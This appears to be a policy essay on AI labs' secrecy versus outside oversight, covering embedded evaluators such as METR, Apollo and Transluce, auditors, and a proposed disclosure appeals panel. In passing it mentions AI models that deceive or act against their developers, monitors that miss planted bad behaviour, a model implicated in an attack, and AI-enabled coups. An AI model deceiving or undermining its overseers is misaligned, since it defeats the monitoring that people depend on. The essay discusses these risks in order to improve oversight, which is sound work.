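The controls help, but the company remains quite likely to lose a model within a few years. The controls are most worthwhile for protecting weights. Security is a weak reason to stop staff from discussing a failed safety test, because the discussion would not help anyone build or run a model.

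### The oversight argument

The three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 argued the opposite in their letter. Korbak and colleagues wrote that people who work on safety see risks before anyone else and need close contact with outside experts to work out what to do. Others add that strict secrecy makes AI less safe because it hides danger from regulators, the public and other researchers, and concentrates power in the few people who know what the models can do.

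Insiders often see danger first. Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos Preview for six weeks when the company announced it in April, and outsiders had heard of it before then only because Anthropic accidentally exposed a draft. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of finished models could not have caught the behaviour behind the attack on Hugging Face, because that behaviour arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests whether models deceive their developers, wants more access and so has an interest in this conclusion, but the timing supports it.

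An insider's warning is a good reason to investigate but not proof, because the first people to see a danger can still misinterpret it. When the evaluator METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it.

Companies can keep less secret from regulators than they could a few years ago. California's SB 53 requires large developers to report on the risks of using their models internally, normally every three months. Delaney and colleagues note that the law gives companies wide discretion over what the reports contain, so officials mostly learn what the companies choose to write. The public learns even less, and other researchers may keep building on a design without knowing that a competitor has already found it unsafe.

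The concern about power partly involves models that companies never release. Delaney and colleagues expect companies to become reluctant to sell models that greatly speed up AI research, because competitors could use them too. The most capable models would then be available only to a few people. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that exclusive access to such models could help a small group seize power, even in a democracy. But if security were weak, the models would go to whoever was best at stealing them, which would not spread power evenly. The danger of a coup is a reason to let several independent institutions see what the best models can do and how the company uses them. The company can allow this without sharing the weights.

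The oversight argument is strongest if people can't give a useful warning without revealing secrets. The hypothetical San Francisco researcher thinks her company could no longer catch a model planning something harmful. She can say so in one sentence. Her evidence would be test results, such as how often the company's monitors missed bad behaviour that she had planted. She would reveal the model's design only if she explained why the monitors failed.

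Most of the warnings from OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 could be made without revealing a secret method. The petition for slower development and Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic didn't require revealing any secrets. The two OpenAI employees who complained that the company wasn't monitoring its newest models properly described a confidential fact, but it would have been of little use to a competitor. Astra is the exception, because outsiders learned the likely reason it was harder to monitor only when The Information named the technique.

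If the researcher publishes a warning without details, however, her company can reply that she is mistaken, and outsiders can't tell who is right. The oversight argument therefore supports releasing test results as well as opinions, or showing the results to someone the public trusts to judge them. It doesn't support releasing model weights, which can be far more useful to a thief than to a regulator.

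### The compatibility argument

If warnings rarely have to reveal the secrets that thieves want, companies could protect those secrets strictly and speak freely about everything else. In an article for Time in October 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI, and Dean Ball, a policy analyst generally sceptical of AI regulation, agreed on a version of this. They wanted companies to disclose what their new models could do, what goals and rules they trained the models to follow, and why they thought the models were safe. Companies could disclose all of this without publishing the weights or the training method.

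Supporters of keeping fewer secrets say that a company can protect a short list better than a long one. Justice Potter Stewart made the same point about government secrets in the Pentagon Papers case in 1971, when he wrote that "when everything is classified, then nothing is classified". People stop taking a label seriously if they see it on trivial documents. But a company that writes the list by itself has good reason to add findings that embarrass it.

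The argument also assumes that safety findings rarely reveal a method. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is good evidence for this, since four competitors could evidently allow a fairly frank discussion of how their models might misbehave. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR study the risk that AI agents inside the companies would act against their developers' wishes, and gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw chains of thought. METR reported that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where it said otherwise.

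Some safety findings need protection. Delaney and colleagues recommend that companies publish summaries of how their models misbehave but send regulators a confidential annex on insider threats, because a public description of the defences could help a thief.

The hardest findings to decide whether to publish are those that reveal both a danger and a method. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the clearest example so far. If AI is greatly speeding up AI research, models may become dangerous before anyone has learned to control them, so the public has a strong interest in knowing. But the evidence may also show competitors which tools and techniques work. Anthropic let METR state its main conclusions about risk freely, but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It told METR it wanted to remove confidential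 information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

Not wanting to speed up competitors is a legitimate reason for secrecy, because faster competitors would make the danger worse. Secrecy also protects Anthropic's business, and a reader cannot tell how much each motive contributed. METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, although it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered. Readers can see how much was withheld, but they still have to trust METR's judgment of what it contained.

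Anthropic's earlier report on the same subject is harder to defend. In August it told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private data that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public sentence was accurate, but it sounded more reassuring than the private version. Anthropic could have published its estimate and its doubts without telling competitors anything about how it trains models.

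Another option is to delay publishing such findings, as software security researchers have long done. A report of a flaw in a web browser warns users but also shows criminals how to attack them, so researchers tell the manufacturer privately and publish after a deadline. From 2021, Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for such flaws, gave manufacturers up to 90 days to repair a flaw, plus 30 days for users to install the repair. The team replaced that policy in November 2026. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, explains that AI now helps attackers find the same flaws sooner and work out an attack from the repair almost at once, so the extra 30 days had started to give people a false sense of secrecy.

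Three days later Anthropic announced a similar change. *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) shortens the company's disclosure deadline from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest.

Disclosure deadlines work for software because a repair makes most of the secret harmless. The *Responsible Disclosure Policy* of Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory that studies how models behave, reflects this. Transluce gives developers advance notice of security vulnerabilities, but a problem counts as one only if a specific, feasible repair exists. It classes most problems with a model's behaviour separately, as "behavioral flaws". No repair would make an unsafe training method useless to competitors. A company could still publish the danger immediately and the method later, once rivals probably have it. Judging by OpenAI's short lead with o1, a delay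 of six months would often be long enough.

### METR inside Anthropic

Companies have begun to let outsiders see secrets and publish conclusions about them. Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it was giving a team from METR access close to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious people or competitors, but evaluators can study that information and publish their conclusions. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

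*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) explains that Anthropic can require redactions but cannot veto a report. METR is allowed to say that Anthropic redacted something and whether the redaction affected its findings. This should discourage Anthropic from hiding bad news, because readers would at least learn that something was missing.

Outside reviewers' disagreements with a company can still reach the public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's models as of mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR (2026) had also reviewed Anthropic's February report, and published both its original review and an updated one with an explanation of the differences. It expected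 Anthropic to change the public report to match.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that none of this makes METR a real check. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges also objects that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can take away any power it has. The objection about power is the most serious. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisors.

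Bank supervisors can also tell the public less than METR can. US law keeps most of their findings about individual banks secret, so customers may never learn why the government forced a bank to change. METR can publish its conclusions, but only for as long as Anthropic lets it in.

Evaluators give spies another target. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key that let them run public models at METR's expense. It also disclosed that in May others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had left exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. An evaluator that worked with five companies and kept notes on its own computers could hold valuable secrets from all of them. Doing the work on each company's equipment reduces this risk but makes it easier for the company to watch the evaluators.

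### OpenAI's four embedded assessors

OpenAI has let outside organisations test early versions of its models since GPT-4. On 12 September 2026, Altman promised independent evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. In October, Korbak and colleagues feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a pretext to abandon the promise. OpenAI continued the work, but the plan it announced on 16 November was more limited than Altman's promise. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors, each with its own task: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside models.

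| Assessor at OpenAI | Task | What can get out | What OpenAI can block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Whether models try to undermine their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Two public reports | Confidential evidence; remarks by staff that Apollo can't confirm |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR's findings | Confidential information |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | A public report on released models | Confidential information; results on internal-only models |
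| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Some findings, though the work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers | Confidential information |

OpenAI may also ask the assessors to delay publication. This is reasonable if a report describes a way to defeat a safeguard and the company needs a few weeks to fix the safeguard. A delay does more harm if OpenAI is about to release the model, because customers would start using it before they learned about the problem.

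Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms in unusual detail. Transluce's staff have six weeks on site, beginning in early December, and OpenAI must approve each staff member. They can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

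The most important restriction on Transluce is the ban on publishing results about internal-only models. These are often OpenAI's most capable models, and the attack on Hugging Face showed that a model can do harm before anyone sells it. OpenAI has some reason for the rule, since a report on an unreleased model could reveal its product plans. The full findings still go to the Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board that also hears disputes about access and redactions. If the committee does nothing, Transluce cannot publicly explain what it found in those models.

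Apollo has a team of six at OpenAI for four months. According to terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

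This rule should ease the worry of OpenAI's Joshua Achiam that product teams would stop confiding in safety staff, because people can speak to Apollo without a careless remark appearing in a report. But if the San Francisco researcher worked at OpenAI and Apollo could not repeat her tests, Apollo would find it hard to publish her warning, because OpenAI, the company she was criticising, would decide whether to confirm her account.

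Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to disclose these limits as an essential part of the agreement. Apollo has already used that right. In early December, it said that OpenAI had narrowed the project, which could leave Apollo unable to reach a firm conclusion, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). A few weeks before OpenAI announced the pilot, Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) had warned that such arrangements "may not amount to much" if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if companies ignored their findings when making decisions.

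NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers said the programme fell far short of Altman's promise. Transluce itself says that its access is not "employee-like". Mowshowitz agrees that OpenAI has not kept the promise, but he welcomes the programme because the assessors are credible and OpenAI hired them voluntarily. OpenAI plans a broader assessment with Transluce in early 2027, which will be a better test of its intentions than a six-week pilot.

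### Auditors under the White House accord

In September 2026, leading companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that includes working with independent auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month after that deadline, so the first auditors may start work before they know which standards to apply.

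According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI presents its embedded assessors as fulfilling the accord. Anthropic is working with METR, the consultancy Accenture and SecureBio, which studies biological risks, but gives them less access and less freedom to publish. A promise to work with auditors does not by itself oblige a company to let them publish. The auditors could give their findings to executives, who could then decide what to make public. Because the accord is voluntary, a company could probably also replace an auditor it disliked.

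A company that pays its auditor can influence the result without saying anything improper. Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron, earned about $52 million from it in 2000, more than half of it for consulting and other non-audit work. Enron collapsed the next year after years of misleading accounts. Brundage and colleagues want frontier AI auditors to disclose their financial ties, work under standard contracts and wait before moving between auditing and the industry. They also propose a body to supervise the auditors, modelled on the one Congress created for company accounts after Enron.

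Under Brundage and colleagues' plan, executives and the board would get the full report, regulators would get it in some cases, and the public would get a summary or a redacted version. More people would therefore know about a danger than under most current arrangements, though the public still might not. Brundage and colleagues admit that auditing methods are immature. Of the four levels of assurance they define, only the highest would let an auditor rule out serious deception by the company, and they don't think the top two are feasible yet. An auditor who approved a company's safety practices in 2027 would still rely partly on what the company chose to show them.

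### Written rules for talking to evaluators

Embedded assessors can't learn much from employees who are afraid to talk to them, so the clear rules that Korbak and colleagues want would also help the assessors. Apollo's agreement restricts what Apollo may publish, but employees also need to know what they may tell Apollo.

A short rule could cover most cases. It might let employees give approved evaluators test results, records of a model's behaviour and incident timelines, require written permission to explain an unreleased design, and ban sharing weights or passwords entirely. The rule would need to name the approved people at each evaluator, the channels staff may use and the manager who can grant permission. If that manager did not reply within, say, two working days, the request could go to the head of safety or the board.

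The dispute over the Hugging Face investigation suggests that emergencies need particular attention. A company could agree on the rule in advance and let investigators record exceptions as they occur. If a dispute arose later, both sides would have a dated record to cite.

The company would still write the rule, and it could refuse permission or forbid so many subjects that little was left to discuss. But an employee who followed the rule would have good evidence that she had acted properly, especially if the company promised not to punish honest mistakes. The rule would also help security investigators distinguish approved conversations from suspicious ones. It would cost little and require no new law.

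### A body to rule on disputed disclosures

In all these arrangements, the company still has a large say in what the public learns. An independent body could decide disputed cases instead. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) proposes the closest thing to this, a Disclosure Coordination Center that would send reports of flaws to everyone affected. At present, a researcher who finds a flaw might tell only one developer, even if several have the same problem. The centre would inform the others, but it would not decide whether a company could keep a finding secret.

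People who fail to get a US government document declassified can appeal to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel, which includes officials from several departments. The panel has released all or part of most documents it has ruled on. This suggests that agencies often keep more secret than they need to, although people probably appeal mainly when they expect to win.

A similar panel for AI could include security specialists, model evaluators and a retired judge. The San Francisco researcher would submit her finding and her company would explain its objection, both in confidence. The panel could allow publication, refuse it, or remove the parts that reveal the design, either permanently or until a set date. In a case like hers, it might let her publish how often the monitors failed but not why. It could send the full version to a regulator at the same time.

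The panel should be more cautious about methods than about test results, because nobody can take back a secret once it is public. But every refusal should have an expiry date, or temporary secrecy would tend to become permanent. The panel would also have to work quickly, because a decision that took six months would be of little use if the company planned to release the model in three weeks.

Such a panel would need legal authority, or contracts in which companies agreed to obey it. Without either, a company could ignore a ruling and dismiss the employee. The panel's members would see the most sensitive disputes from every company, so foreign spies would try to recruit them, and companies would try to influence who got appointed. The panel could not help an employee who was too frightened to bring a case. No AI company has yet agreed to let an outside body overrule it on what its employees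 may disclose.
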